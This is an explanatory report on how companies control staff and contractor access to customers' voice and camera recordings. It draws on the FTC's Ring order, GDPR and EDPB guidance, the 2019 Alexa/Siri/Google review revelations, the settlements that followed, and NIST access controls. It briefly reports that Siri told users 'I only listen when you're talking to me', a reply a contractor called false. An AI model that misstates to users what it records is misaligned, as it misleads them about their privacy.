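The settlements establish what each company must now do, because the courts kept the power to enforce the orders. They also show how the FTC read the law in 2023, but not whether a court would agree. Ring never contested Count II before a judge, so the case did not resolve whether undisclosed staff access is a substantial injury when nobody misuses it.

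The FTC has returned most of Ring's payment to customers. In April 2024 it sent 117,044 PayPal payments totalling more than $5.6 million, or about $48 each. The recipients had owned certain devices, such as indoor cameras, at times when unauthorised users may have had access to videos. They did not have to prove that anyone had watched them, which few could have done. Many never collected the money, and refunds from that first round came to just over $3.9 million, according to the FTC. A second round in August 2025 brought the total to more than $5.4 million, and the FTC has since begun sending payments through Zelle, a bank transfer service, to people who had not accepted earlier ones.

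The FTC does not appear to have taken public action against Ring or Amazon for breaching either order. That is weak evidence that the companies have complied. Ring must send the FTC its first independent assessment but later ones only on request, and the order does not require it to publish any of them.

The law firm WilmerHale predicted in 2023 that the FTC would keep applying its broad view of unfairness and would probably make staff access a focus. There is little sign of that focus so far. A later FTC case against Verkada, another camera company, concerned a hacker who viewed patients in psychiatric hospitals and women's health clinics. No regulator in the United States or Europe appears to have concluded a case in 2025 or 2026 that was mainly about employees' access to recordings from consumer devices. The Ring order remains the most useful American model for controls on that access,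 but it binds only Ring.

### What European law requires

European law places duties on the company, so a regulator does not need to show substantial injury. Three parts of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) apply directly to staff access.

Article 32 of the GDPR requires companies to have security appropriate to the risk, including the risk of unauthorised access. Article 25 requires them to build data protection into their systems from the start and, by default, to process only the data that each purpose needs. That limit covers who can access the data as well as how much the company collects, so it is close to a legal duty of least privilege. A camera company that gave every engineer access to every video would have trouble meeting it, even if no engineer ever watched one.

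Unlike the Ring order, neither article prescribes a set of controls. A company has to choose measures that suit its own risks and be able to defend the choice. One option is pseudonymisation, replacing names and other identifiers with codes that the company can reverse only with information it keeps separately. An annotator who sees a code instead of a customer's name can still label the clip. Europrivacy, a data protection certification scheme, reports that draft guidelines from the EDPB say pseudonymisation can help companies meet both articles.

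The third part concerns contractors. The GDPR calls an organisation a *controller* if it decides why and how to process personal data, and a *processor* if it handles the data on a controller's behalf. A company that sends clips to an outside labelling firm is normally the controller, and the labelling firm is its processor. Under Article 28, the controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees. The contract must limit them to the controller's documented instructions, commit their staff to confidentiality and allow audits. The company still has its own duties when it hires a contractor.

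Camera glasses complicate this arrangement because they constantly record people who have no relationship with the company. The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), adopted on 13 October, sets out who is responsible for the data. Someone who films a friend and shares the video only with family is generally exempt from the GDPR, because the law does not cover purely personal activities. The exemption does not cover the manufacturer or the provider of the AI service. A provider that analyses an image containing other people to answer the wearer's question can be a controller. The EDPB said in announcing the statement that these companies cannot transfer their obligations to users.

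The board was sceptical about using such footage to train AI. SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026) quotes the board as saying that companies would struggle to get valid consent from bystanders, and that consent obtained after the recording would be invalid. The main alternative to consent is *legitimate interest*, which lets a company process data if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. The board did not rule this out, but said it would be "particularly difficult to demonstrate" for AI training while bystanders often do not know the glasses are recording.

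This affects human review because annotation is part of AI training. Suppose a woman wearing camera glasses agrees to let reviewers label her clips, and one clip shows a man at the next table. Her consent as the account holder would be enough under the rules Ring accepted, but under the EDPB's reading it does not cover the man, and the company needs a separate legal basis for processing his image. A company whose consent screen satisfies an American order could therefore still violate European law.

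The EDPB's statement is not binding on any specific company and names no manufacturer, according to Rijo (2026) in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*. The board calls it preliminary. National regulators would have to apply its reasoning in individual cases, and some are already examining products. Hamburg's authority, for example, published a 53-page technical report on Meta's glasses in September 2026. Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, asks in *Smart glasses* who can access footage once it reaches the cloud, a question it says wearers often overlook.

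*EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports that EU member states are backing amendments to the GDPR that would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a basis for training AI and remove the unconditional right to object. If the EU adopts them, companies will find it easier to justify holding glasses footage for training. The amendments concern whether a company may use the footage, and would not by themselves excuse it from controlling which of its staff and contractors can open it.

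## Deciding whether people may review recordings, and getting consent

Before a company decides which staff may open customers' recordings, it has to decide whether anyone needs to open them at all, and whose recordings would be enough. In 2019 journalists revealed that Amazon, Google and Apple all had people listen to a sample of ordinary customers' requests without plainly telling those customers.

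### What reporters found in 2019

Bloomberg published the first account in April, based on interviews with seven people who had worked on Amazon's review programme. It reported that thousands of employees and contractors listened to Alexa recordings, and that one reviewer could get through 1,000 clips in a nine-hour shift. The clips came with the customer's first name, an account number and the device's serial number, but not the customer's full name, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Amazon listens in to Alexa recordings to "improve the customer experience"*. Trusted Reviews pointed out that Amazon's public FAQ told customers only that it used their requests "to train our speech recognition and natural language understanding systems". This was accurate, but few readers would have guessed from it that people listened to the recordings.

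The Belgian broadcaster VRT followed in July with *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room*, for which reporters listened to more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings. In 153 of them, or up to 15%, nobody had said "Okay Google". These included bedroom conversations, family rows and work calls. The share of accidental recordings was probably lower across all Google's recordings, because VRT reported that Google sent reviewers commands its software had struggled with.

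Google had replaced each user's name with a serial number, but the reporters heard addresses in the recordings and used them to find some of the speakers. One couple recognised their son and grandchild. Reviewers also had to look up unfamiliar names and addresses on Google or Facebook to spell them correctly, so their work often revealed who was speaking. Google replied in *More information about our processes to safeguard speech data* that it told reviewers not to transcribe background conversations, but a reviewer still has to hear a conversation to decide that it is background.

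Later that month a contractor told The Guardian that people grading Siri's answers regularly heard medical consultations, apparent drug deals and couples having sex. Accidental recordings were the most sensitive, and the contractor said they came most often from the Apple Watch and the HomePod speaker. Even the sound of a zip could wake Siri. The contractor gave no figure for how often this happened. In IAPP's *Former contractor offers details on listening to Siri recordings*, another former contractor remembered mostly ordinary commands with occasional personal details. Both accounts could be accurate, because Siri graders also heard more than 1,000 recordings a shift. If one recording in 500 were intimate, each grader would hear about two a shift.

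The companies stressed how little they reviewed. Google said it reviewed about 0.2% of audio clips. Apple told The Guardian that it graded less than 1% of daily Siri activations, and a month later said it reviewed less than 0.2% of requests. Even at 0.2%, a regular user has a substantial chance of being heard. Suppose a household makes ten requests a day and the company picks one request in 500 at random. Reviewers would hear, on average, roughly seven of that household's requests in a year, and fewer than one such household in 1,000 would go the whole year without being heard.

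### What the companies changed

Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Johannes Caspar, began an urgent procedure to stop Google's reviews of recordings for three months from 1 August 2019, the longest period the GDPR allows for such a measure. The Local's *Germany orders Google to stop listening in on audio recordings* (2019) reported that Google suspended review across the EU before he issued a formal order, but his office's annual report, HmbBfDI's *28. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2019* (2020), describes a prohibition that Google obeyed. In the regulator's view, Google could resume only if users actively agreed to the storage of their audio and Google warned them about false activations and unnoticed recording. The regulator was also concerned about relatives, flatmates, colleagues and visitors whose voices the devices pick up.

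Google apologised in September. *Doing more to protect your privacy with the Assistant* said that Google had paused human transcription worldwide and would resume it for existing users' audio only if they reconfirmed the Voice & Audio Activity setting, which would now mention human reviewers. This met much of the regulator's first condition. On the second, Google described work to reduce accidental activations but did not say that the setting would warn people about them. Customers who wanted to keep recordings in their own account also had to accept possible human review, because the same setting controlled both.

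Apple went further on audio, promising in *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019) to stop keeping recordings by default. Only its own employees would listen to recordings from customers who opted in, and they would work to delete accidental ones. But Apple continued to use computer-generated transcripts from everyone. iClarified's *Apple Posts New Support Document on Siri Privacy and Grading* (2019) reported that Apple kept these transcripts for up to six months, even for customers who had not opted in.

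Amazon left human review on by default and let customers opt out. According to Gizmodo, the opt-out was in the settings menu under "Alexa Privacy", then "Manage How Your Data Improves Alexa". Dave Limp, who ran Amazon's devices business, told GeekWire that the company had considered turning review off by default but decided against it. He said that, given another chance, he would have been more open about why and when Amazon used human reviewers.

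Apple's *Our longstanding privacy commitment with Siri* (2025) repeated that the company keeps no Siri audio unless the user explicitly opts in. However, PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, reported in 2025 that Apple may keep samples from those users for up to two years and that outside contractors may review them. If so, Apple has abandoned its 2019 promise that only employees would listen, and customers who opted in under that promise did not agree to review by contractors.

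Google states that it does not save Assistant audio by default, but that human reviewers, some of them outside the company, read and annotate the text of users' queries. Reviewers may therefore read questions from a customer who has never opted in to anything. Google separates the queries from the user's account before review, but the text can still be as revealing as the audio if the question is about a rash or a divorce.

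Amazon's March 2025 change affected where Amazon processes speech more than who hears it, despite alarming headlines. Amazon said that fewer than 0.03% of Echo users had turned on the on-device option it was withdrawing, according to KIRO 7. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Amazon would move those customers to a setting that deletes their audio after handling each request. That should leave no audio for reviewers to open later, although the setting may not cover transcripts. Shibu (2025) noted in *Amazon Is Ending an Important Privacy Feature for Alexa Echo Devices* that customers who do not let Amazon save recordings may lose Voice ID, which recognises who is speaking.

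### The lawsuits and the French inquiry

Customers in the United States sued Apple and Google, alleging that their voice assistants recorded private conversations without a wake word. Both companies settled and denied wrongdoing. Apple agreed to pay $95 million. The judge gave final approval on 16 October 2025, according to *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million* by Lowey, a law firm that represented the customers. Fortune (2025) reported that the customers' lawyers had estimated Apple could owe roughly $1.5 billion if the case went to trial. Customers could claim for up to five devices and initially expected as much as $20 for each. They received about $8.02, according to iDrop News' *Apple's $95M Siri Settlement Payouts Are Arriving*.

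A judge gave preliminary approval to Google's $68 million settlement in March 2026 and scheduled the final hearing for 1 October, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Google Assistant $68 Million Privacy Settlement Gets First Nod* (2026). The settlement covers people who bought Google's devices. PPC Land reported that it also covers Assistant users and members of their households whose conversations Google recorded by accident or disclosed to outside review firms. Some of those household members had never accepted Google's terms, so Google could not have relied on the terms as their consent.

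Neither settlement decides whether a company needs consent for human review. The claims combined human review with accidental recording and a separate, much more serious allegation that the companies used private conversations to target advertising. Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026) mentions the advertising claim but not the reviewers.

A French inquiry deals more directly with people reviewing recordings. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, complained to the Paris prosecutor in February 2025, relying on Thomas Le Bonniec, who had analysed Siri recordings for an Apple subcontractor in Ireland in 2019. The national cybercrime agency is leading the investigation, and the complaint opened the way for a French class action, according to a Politico report quoted in *French Siri Spying Lawsuit*. Le Bonniec wants investigators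 to establish how many recordings Apple has made since 2014 and where it stores them. SC Media reported Apple's reply that it has never sold Siri data or used it for marketing profiles, which addresses the advertising allegation but not the complaint about people listening.

### When a person needs to listen

The companies defend human review by saying that people catch mistakes that software misses, which is plausible at least for false wake-ups. Google also argued that it needed reviewers who knew a language's accents and nuances. Limp said that information from the first 90 days after Alexa's launch in Hindi had improved the assistant's accuracy by 30 to 35%.

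Limp claimed more than that number supports. He did not say how much of the gain came from people listening and how much from having more Hindi speech. The number does show that a broad range of speakers is valuable, but Amazon could have asked Hindi speakers to take part. Apple and Google moved to an opt-in system for audio and kept developing their assistants, so default access to audio was not essential, though neither company said in its announcement how much accuracy it lost.

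How many recordings a company needs depends on what it wants to find out. To measure an error rate *p* to within a margin *E*, with 95% confidence, it needs roughly this many randomly chosen recordings:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *E*²

A company does not need access to every customer's audio to find out how well its product works. If about 15% of activations are false and the company wants to know the rate to within two percentage points, it needs a sample of about 1,225 recordings, or somewhat more if many of them came from the same homes. One reviewer working at the pace Bloomberg described could review 1,225 recordings in less than two shifts, and a few hundred volunteers could supply them within days.

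Rare errors are harder to find. To have a 95% chance of catching even one example of an error that occurs once in 10,000 requests, the company needs about 30,000 recordings, and it needs many examples to train a model to avoid the error. The need for so many recordings is the strongest argument for using customers' recordings. Software can still do some of the searching, because customers who get a wrong answer often cancel, rephrase or repeat their request, and the company can count those events without anyone listening.

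Limp said in 2019 that Amazon might eventually replace human reviewers with methods such as *federated learning*, but that this was not yet possible. Federated learning trains a model on customers' devices, which send back changes to the model instead of the recordings. A company that says in late 2026 that it still can't replace human reviewers with such methods should be able to show recent tests that support the claim.

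A product team that asks for human review should therefore name the error it wants to fix, explain why it can't find the cause using logs or volunteers' recordings, and estimate how many clips it needs. For example, a proposal to review 2,000 clips to find out why the kitchen timer fails for Glaswegians might be approved, but a proposal to review clips "to improve Alexa" would not.

### Whose recordings to use

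If people do need to listen, the company can get recordings from several sources. The ratings below are judgements, because costs and coverage vary by product.

| Source | Coverage of real errors | Cost | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data (computer-generated speech or video) | Poor for errors that nobody anticipated | Low per clip once the generator works | Best, if the company did not build the generator from customers' recordings |
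| Paid volunteers | Good for common errors, weaker for rare ones | High, because the company must recruit, equip and pay people | Good, though volunteers' visitors may appear |
| Clips that customers made public | Patchy, because people post unusual events | Low | Mixed, because people who post a clip may not expect staff to label it |
| Customers who opt in | Good, but skewed towards people who say yes | Moderate | Good if the request is clear, though guests have not agreed |
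| All customers except those who opt out | Best | Lowest | Worst, because many do not know they are taking part |

Synthetic data suits errors that engineers can already describe. For example, they can generate a wake word in 50 accents over the noise of a kettle, and they know the right transcript because they wrote it. But they are unlikely to think of generating an unexpected sound, such as a zip, that a device might mistake for the wake word.

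Paid volunteers can supply sounds and scenes that engineers would not invent, particularly if they use the device at home for several weeks. Nest's use of cameras in employees' homes is similar, although employees may find it awkward to refuse a manager. Public clips help mainly with doorbell cameras, because hardly anyone posts footage from a nursery or their requests to a smart speaker.

Recordings from customers who opt in come closest to the full range of real use, but their main weakness is that these customers may differ from everyone else. If older people or speakers of a minority language opt in less often, the assistant may improve more slowly for them. A company can check for this without listening to anyone who refused, by comparing how often customers who opted in and those who refused repeat or cancel requests. If those who refused have more trouble, the company can pay volunteers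 with similar voices to provide recordings.

That check removes much of the reason for opt-out sampling. Opt-out sampling includes people who never respond to a request for permission, which is its advantage, but the company does not know what those people want. A company can sensibly start with synthetic data and volunteers, then ask customers to opt in to help with the errors that remain, and leave everyone else's recordings alone.

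### Whether accepting the terms counts as consent

Critics of the 2019 programmes argued that people do not agree to something by accepting terms they have not read. VRT found that Google's terms did not mention human listeners, and The Guardian found no explicit disclosure in Apple's consumer privacy documents. Even customers who read these documents in full could not have agreed to human review. Where terms do mention review, ticking a box is still weak evidence of agreement, as the FTC argued in Ring's case.

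Very few Echo owners chose to keep their speech on the device, but only three models offered that option, and it concerned sending audio to Amazon, not people listening to it. The tiny share is better evidence that people rarely change a default than that customers do not care very much. For the same reason, a low rate of opting out of human review would not show that customers approve of it.

The critics' argument also has a limit, because a clear request does not guarantee a considered answer. People setting up a new speaker want to hear music and will press whichever button lets them continue. The company can help by asking later, once the speaker works and the customer has some idea of what it records.

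### Rewriting a vague clause

The consent definition in the FTC's order against Ring is a useful drafting standard, even for companies the order does not bind. It requires agreement that is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It also requires a separate disclosure that is hard to miss, easy to understand and contains everything material to the decision.

Suppose a company that makes smart speakers has this sentence in its terms of service: "We may use your recordings to improve our products and services." It wants employees and an outside firm to listen to clips and correct transcripts. A week after set-up, its app could show a full screen with this text:

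> **May people listen to some of your recordings?**
>
> If you say yes, our employees and workers at Northfield Data, a company we hire, will listen to some of your recordings and read the transcripts. They correct mistakes, and we use the corrections to train our speech software.
>
> Your speaker sometimes records by accident. Reviewers may hear private conversations, including your children or guests.
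>
> We remove your name and account number, but a reviewer might still recognise you from your voice or from what you say.
>
> We delete the review copies after 90 days. You can change your answer at any time in Settings, under "People who listen". We will then delete any copies we still have, but we cannot undo training that has already happened.
>
> Your speaker will work the same whichever you choose.
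>
> **[Yes, people may listen]**  **[No, people may not listen]**

The heading replaces "use" with "listen" because a customer could reasonably take "use" to mean processing by a computer. It asks only about people listening to recordings. Separate questions should cover saving recordings to the customer's own history and using them to train software without human review. Google's 2019 setting combined these choices. Someone who wants to keep a recording of their daughter's first request to the speaker should not have to share it with a contractor.

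The first paragraph identifies the people involved and their task, instead of using the phrase "improve our products and services". It mentions transcripts because permission to hear audio may not cover reading text, and because reviewers may learn just as much from the text. Because it names the outside firm and the reviewers' task, the company should ask again before sending anything to another firm or to reviewers doing a different job.

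The warning about accidental recordings does the most to make consent informed, but marketing staff will probably want to cut it. Without it, customers would assume that reviewers hear only deliberate requests, such as asking for the weather. Hamburg's regulator required Google to give the same warning. The sentence about recognising a speaker is included because VRT's reporters were able to recognise speakers even after Google had removed the names.

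Customers can see how long their consent lasts from the 90-day limit and the instructions for changing their answer. The company needs a working deletion process before it promises deletion, and it must be able to find every review copy, including those at Northfield. Some customers may refuse if the company admits that it cannot undo earlier training, but those who care about this would otherwise be agreeing to something they had misunderstood.

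A customer who is assured that the speaker will work the same either way can refuse without losing anything, which supports the claim that consent is freely given. If a feature does need saved audio, as Amazon's Voice ID may, the company can ask to store it when the customer turns on that feature, but it has no reason to require human review as well.

The buttons for agreeing and refusing should have the same size and colour, and neither should be preselected. The Ring definition rules out interfaces designed to undermine people's choices, and it does not count closing or muting a message as agreement. If a customer swipes the screen away, the app should therefore record a refusal, and it should not keep asking until the customer agrees.

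The definition also requires the disclosure to use the same medium as the message around it. If the customer sets up the speaker by voice, the speaker has to read the disclosure aloud at a speed people can follow. Nothing else in the message may contradict the disclosure, so a line such as "Your conversations stay private!" at the top of the screen would invalidate the consent. The company should also check the assistant's stock replies. In 2019, when asked whether it was always listening, Siri replied, "I only listen when you're talking to me", which the contractor who spoke to The Guardian called false.

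Only the person holding the phone answers the consent screen, however well it is designed. The company can ask that person to tell the rest of the household, and it can require reviewers to stop listening and delete a clip as soon as they realise it was recorded by accident. By then they will already have heard part of it, which is another reason to send reviewers as few clips as possible.

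## Limiting which staff can open which recordings

After a company decides which recordings people may review, and why, it has to enforce that decision by limiting what each login can open. A written policy achieves little without those limits. Amazon had a written "least permission" policy for Alexa, but according to the government, thousands of its employees had access they did not need.

The work has four steps:

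1. List every place that holds recordings or copies of them.
2. List every role that opens them, including software that opens them on behalf of staff.
3. For each role, decide which recordings it may open, what it may do with them and for how long.
4. Remove every other permission.

If a company locks the main video store before it has found the copies, staff who still need the recordings for their work will use the copies. Companies may be tempted to remove permissions first anyway, because that shows results quickly.

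Companies can take many of the controls they need from *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a public catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The catalogue gives each control a code, such as AC-6 for least privilege. An August 2025 update did not change the controls discussed here.

### Counting what staff can open

Under AC-6 in STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, users should have only the access "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". "Tasks" is a stricter limit than "job function", the term used in the FTC's order against Ring. A support agent's job is to help any customer who calls, so a lenient manager could argue that the job requires access to every customer's video. If access depends on the task, an agent finding out why one doorbell keeps missing visitors should be able to open only that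 doorbell's recordings.

Suppose a camera company has 1,000 staff and 1,000,000 customer accounts, and every employee can open every account. There are then a billion possible pairings of an employee with a household that employee could watch.

Suppose the security team asks whether each employee needs access, decides that 200 support agents do, and removes everyone else's access. This cuts off 80% of the staff, but any agent can still open any customer's recordings, which leaves 200 million possible pairs of agent and customer.

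The team then asks which recordings each agent needs today. It limits each agent to accounts for which they have an approved support ticket, and access to each account expires after 24 hours. If each agent has 20 approved tickets, 4,000 agent-account pairs are open at once.

| Rule | Staff-account pairs open at once |
|---|---|
| All staff can open all accounts | 1,000,000,000 |
| Only support agents can open accounts, but they can open all of them | 200,000,000 |
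| Agents need an approved ticket, but access never expires (after 250 working days) | 1,000,000 |
| Agents need an approved ticket, and access expires after 24 hours | 4,000 |

The third row assumes that each agent gets 20 tickets a day, always for new accounts. If access never expires, an agent who has worked there for a year can open video from 5,000 households, nearly all of which had their problems fixed long ago.

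These figures measure how much access exists, not how likely someone is to misuse it. An employee who wants to watch his former girlfriend needs only one pair. If he can create a ticket for any account and approve it himself, he can still open her recordings, so the 4,000 figure is falsely reassuring. The company therefore has to control who can create tickets as well as how many are open.

Each account also counts as one in these figures, although it may hold months of video. A doorbell that records 20 clips a day and keeps them for 180 days holds 3,600 clips, but an agent handling a complaint about one night may need only three.

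### Finding every store and every role

NIST's control CM-12, information location, covers finding where information is held, and an enhancement adds automated tools to help with the search. A company can also check its list with a test clip. An employee films herself holding a card with an unusual phrase and reading it aloud, then shares the clip with support and marks it as available for training. A week later, the security team searches every system it knows of for the clip, its transcript and any written description. The search often turns up copies that nobody would list from memory, such as an attachment to a support ticket or a file on a test server.

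The company should compile the list of roles from system records as well as from managers, who tend to know what their staff are supposed to do but not what their logins allow. The security team can export the permissions for each store of recordings and compare them with the last three months of use. This will show access that people have not used and work that no manager mentioned, and the company has to decide whether that work should continue.

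Access limits should also apply to software. STIGViewer's text of AC-6 applies least privilege to processes that act on a user's behalf. If the company gives support agents an AI assistant that can search the written descriptions of every customer's clips, an agent who cannot open his neighbour's video could still ask the assistant when she usually leaves for work. To prevent this, the assistant should have only the permissions that the person using it has for the ticket they are working on.

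The company can then write down the limits for each role. For a maker of home cameras, they might look like this:

| Role | Which recordings | Which actions | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Clips the customer has approved for an open ticket | Play | Until the ticket closes, or 24 hours at most |
| Annotator | An assigned batch from people who have consented, without names or account numbers | Play and label | Until the batch is finished |
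| Engineer fixing a fault | Volunteers' clips from the affected camera model | Play and run tests | One week, renewable |
| Legal request handler | The account and dates named in the request | Play and export one copy | Until the company has answered the request |
| Storage administrator | Encrypted files that the administrator cannot decrypt | Move, back up and delete | While in the job |
| Billing analyst | None | None | Not applicable |

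The entries in the "actions" column need as much justification as those in the other columns. An annotator who can play a clip but not export it can still do the work. Deletion also needs limits, because someone who can delete recordings could destroy evidence of what he watched. The limits in the storage administrator's row are effective only if the company separates the files from the decryption keys. A stronger design leaves the keys with the customer.

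Removing the remaining permissions will disrupt some legitimate work, so a cautious company starts with permissions that nobody has used for 90 days. It then removes the others one team at a time, with someone on hand to restore access if a legitimate task fails. It should also set a finish date, because each stage leaves some group with its old access, as happened when Ring narrowed access in stages.

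### Permissions based on roles and on circumstances

*Role-based access control*, AC-3(7) in the catalogue, attaches permissions to a role and then assigns people to it. When a billing analyst joins, she gets the billing role, which has no access to video. This prevents the most obvious kind of excessive access. An auditor can easily check it by reading a list of roles and seeing who is in each.

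However, roles are too coarse for support work. All 200 agents have the same role, and giving each of them a separate role for each customer would be impractical. Companies that keep adding roles end up with a list that is hard to understand.

*Attribute-based access control*, AC-3(13), handles this better. When someone tries to open a recording, the system checks facts about the person, the recording and the circumstances. A rule for support agents could read:

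> Allow playback if the person is a support agent assigned to an open ticket for this account and the customer approved this clip less than 24 hours ago.

If any of those conditions is false, the employee can't open the clip. The same method could limit the floodlight engineer in the FTC's Ring complaint to video from outdoor devices.

Attribute rules, however, are only as reliable as the facts they use. Ring advertised its Stick Up Cam for use indoors or outdoors, so a rule based on the camera's model would treat a camera in a bedroom the same as one in a garden. A rule based on the customer's label would fail if she moved the camera and forgot to change the label. Attribute rules are also harder to audit, because the list of people who can open a clip may change from one hour to the next. The company needs a tool that can show who could open any clip at any past time.

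Most companies will need both methods. They can use roles to exclude staff who should never see video, and attributes to determine which clips everyone else may open.

### Access for one task at a time

Under just-in-time access, an agent cannot open any customer's video by default. When a ticket arrives, the system grants the agent access to the relevant clips for a limited time. It automatically withdraws access when the agent closes the ticket or the time runs out, whichever comes first.

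This prevents staff from browsing old cases. It also limits the damage from a stolen agent password, because the thief can reach at most the tickets open that day. However, it delays support, and support stops if the ticket system fails. Some cases will also outlast the time limit. A company can set the limit based on how long its tickets usually take. If nine in ten close within six hours, 24 hours is generous, and agents on the remaining cases can ask for an extension.

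Tying access to a ticket helps only if the agent cannot invent the ticket. Tickets should start with a customer's call, message or request in the app, and the system should assign them to whichever agent is free. An agent who wants to open a particular person's account would then have to wait for that person to ask for help and happen to be assigned the ticket. Some work starts inside the company, for example when an engineer notices that a group of cameras has stopped recording, and someone else needs to approve those tickets.

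Customer approval is a stronger check. The app could show a request such as "May Dana from support watch clips from your front door, Tuesday 9 p.m. to midnight? Access ends in 24 hours." An agent who wanted to snoop on a customer would have to alert that customer first.

Customers cannot easily approve access when they are unable to open the app, which may be the reason they contacted support. The company can text them a one-time code instead. Customer approval also does little to protect other people in the recording. For example, a man who still controls the account for a camera in the house where his former wife lives can approve a support agent's access to video of her.

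Requiring a second employee to approve access is useful when the customer is not involved. NIST calls this dual authorization, AC-3(2). The approver should not be the requester's friend or work for the same manager, which is related to NIST's control on separation of duties, AC-5. Someone trying to misuse access would then need an accomplice or a careless approver.

If the hypothetical company required second-person approval for all 4,000 tickets a day, at two minutes each, the reviews would take about 133 hours, or the full working day of 17 people. Each reviewer would see 240 requests a shift, almost all of them legitimate, and would probably start clicking "approve" without reading them. Second-person approval makes more sense for a few requests a day, such as exporting video for the police, opening a customer's recording without consent or giving an engineer access to hundreds of accounts.

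### What the viewing tool should leave out

An agent with permission to watch a clip should watch it in a tool that does little besides play it. Four restrictions directly address the FTC's allegations against Ring.

Staff should not be able to search for recordings by a customer's name or email address, which is how a Ring employee found a colleague's camera in January 2018. If the tool opens only from a ticket, staff have no search box to misuse. This makes it harder to help callers who do not know which account they used, but a separate identity check can find the account and attach it to the ticket without showing the agent any video.

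The tool should also hide the names that customers give their cameras, because Ring's engineer used them in 2017 to find cameras in bedrooms and bathrooms. An agent can refer to "camera 2" and let the customer say which one she means, though this will slow some calls.

Blocking downloads keeps staff from saving a clip to a laptop or sharing the file in a group chat, where the company can no longer withdraw access. Engineers' testing software may need the file itself, so the company can give them a separate computer environment where they can run tests but cannot copy files out. Neither restriction stops someone from filming the screen with a phone.

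Finally, the tool should limit how many recordings a person can open in an hour. An agent rarely needs hundreds, and a low limit would interrupt prolonged browsing even if every other control had failed. Some tasks will need a higher limit, so the company should set limits by role and adjust them after watching normal work for a few weeks.

These limits work only if the company also closes other routes to the same recordings, such as the web interface that The Information described at Ring's Kyiv office. A tester should log in as a support agent and try to reach a clip without using the tool, for example by pasting the clip's web address into a browser or querying the database.

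### How good limits wear away

A company can limit access correctly and still find two years later that half the staff can open recordings again. These limits usually weaken for ordinary reasons.

New copies can put recordings outside the access limits. For example, an engineer investigating a fault might copy 500 clips to a test server, fix the fault and leave the clips there. The test server has a weaker login because nobody expected it to hold anything private. The company can repeat the test-clip search every few months, but it also helps to give every working copy an owner and a deletion date when the engineer creates it. The system then deletes the copy unless someone renews the date.

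Shared accounts spread because they are convenient. For example, a team under pressure creates a login called "support-night" and gives everyone the password, including temporary staff. The system then cannot apply limits to a particular agent, and nobody can tell from the log who used "support-night" to watch a clip at 2 a.m. AC-2(9) restricts shared accounts, but a sensible company bans them altogether for access to recordings. If it has to keep one for an old system, it should change the password whenever someone leaves the team. According to Open Security Architecture, a site that publishes security control guidance, this step is now part of the main AC-2 control.

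Emergency access is harder to refuse. If the storage system fails at 3 a.m. and customers are losing video, an engineer may need to get in before anyone can approve it. Many companies keep a special login for this, often called a *break-glass* account after the glass on a fire alarm. But if someone uses it because the normal process is slow, and nothing bad happens, the team may be using it routinely by the end of the year.

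NIST's catalogue covers emergency access with AC-3(10), audited override, and AC-2(2), automated management of temporary and emergency accounts. Emergency access should expire within an hour or two and immediately alert someone outside the engineer's team. The next day, the engineer should explain in writing what happened and which recordings they opened. The company should also count how often emergency access is used. If it was used twice in January and 40 times in June, the company should find out whether the system is breaking more often or the normal approval process is too slow. If the process is too slow and the company reprimands staff without fixing it, they will just learn to hide the workaround.

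Employees also keep their old permissions when they change roles. When an annotator moves to customer support and then to marketing, each new manager requests the access she needs, but nobody checks which permissions she should lose. After ten years, the most trusted people in a company have often accumulated the broadest access without anyone deciding they should have all of it.

The Ring order requires an access review at least once a year. If a company does only that, an employee who changes jobs the day after a review could keep the old access for almost a year. Reviews also fail when managers approve all 60 names on a list without checking them. NIST lists periodic review as AC-6(7), and Open Security Architecture notes that the current version of AC-2 also requires notice, by a deadline the company chooses, when a worker transfers or no longer needs certain information. A company that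 can update an employee's pay on the day she changes jobs can also remove her old permissions that day. The yearly review then catches mistakes, and managers will do it better if the list shows when each person last used the access.

Just-in-time access greatly reduces this problem, because an agent who moves to marketing loses her last ticket within 24 hours. She keeps the role that lets her receive new tickets, so the company still has to remove that role.

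### The lawsuit over engineers' access at WhatsApp

A lawsuit against Meta, which owns the messaging service WhatsApp, shows how hard it can be for outsiders to establish how much access staff have. Attaullah Baig, who says he was WhatsApp's head of security, sued in September 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025) reported his claim that he had warned of failures that gave 1,500 WhatsApp engineers "unrestricted access to user data". The lawsuit concerns user data in general, not recordings from a home device.

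Baig says he found the problems in 2021, soon after he joined. He alleges that he wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in January 2024 that the central security team had falsified reports to hide decisions not to address the risk of people taking data out of the company. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the WhatsApp Whistleblower Lawsuit* describes his claim that two years of retaliation followed, including worse performance ratings. Meta fired him in February 2025, less than two months after he told Zuckerberg that he had gone to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors.

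Meta disputes Baig's account. Carl Woog, a WhatsApp vice president, said Baig was dismissed for poor performance and was making "distorted claims". Meta told SecurityWeek that several senior engineers had independently judged his work to be below expectations. It also says he was a junior engineering manager with several directors above him, not the head of security, although his lawyer gave reporters emails in which Meta employees used that title. In his statement, Woog did not say how many engineers could open user data, a number a company could give if it had listed its roles and their permissions.

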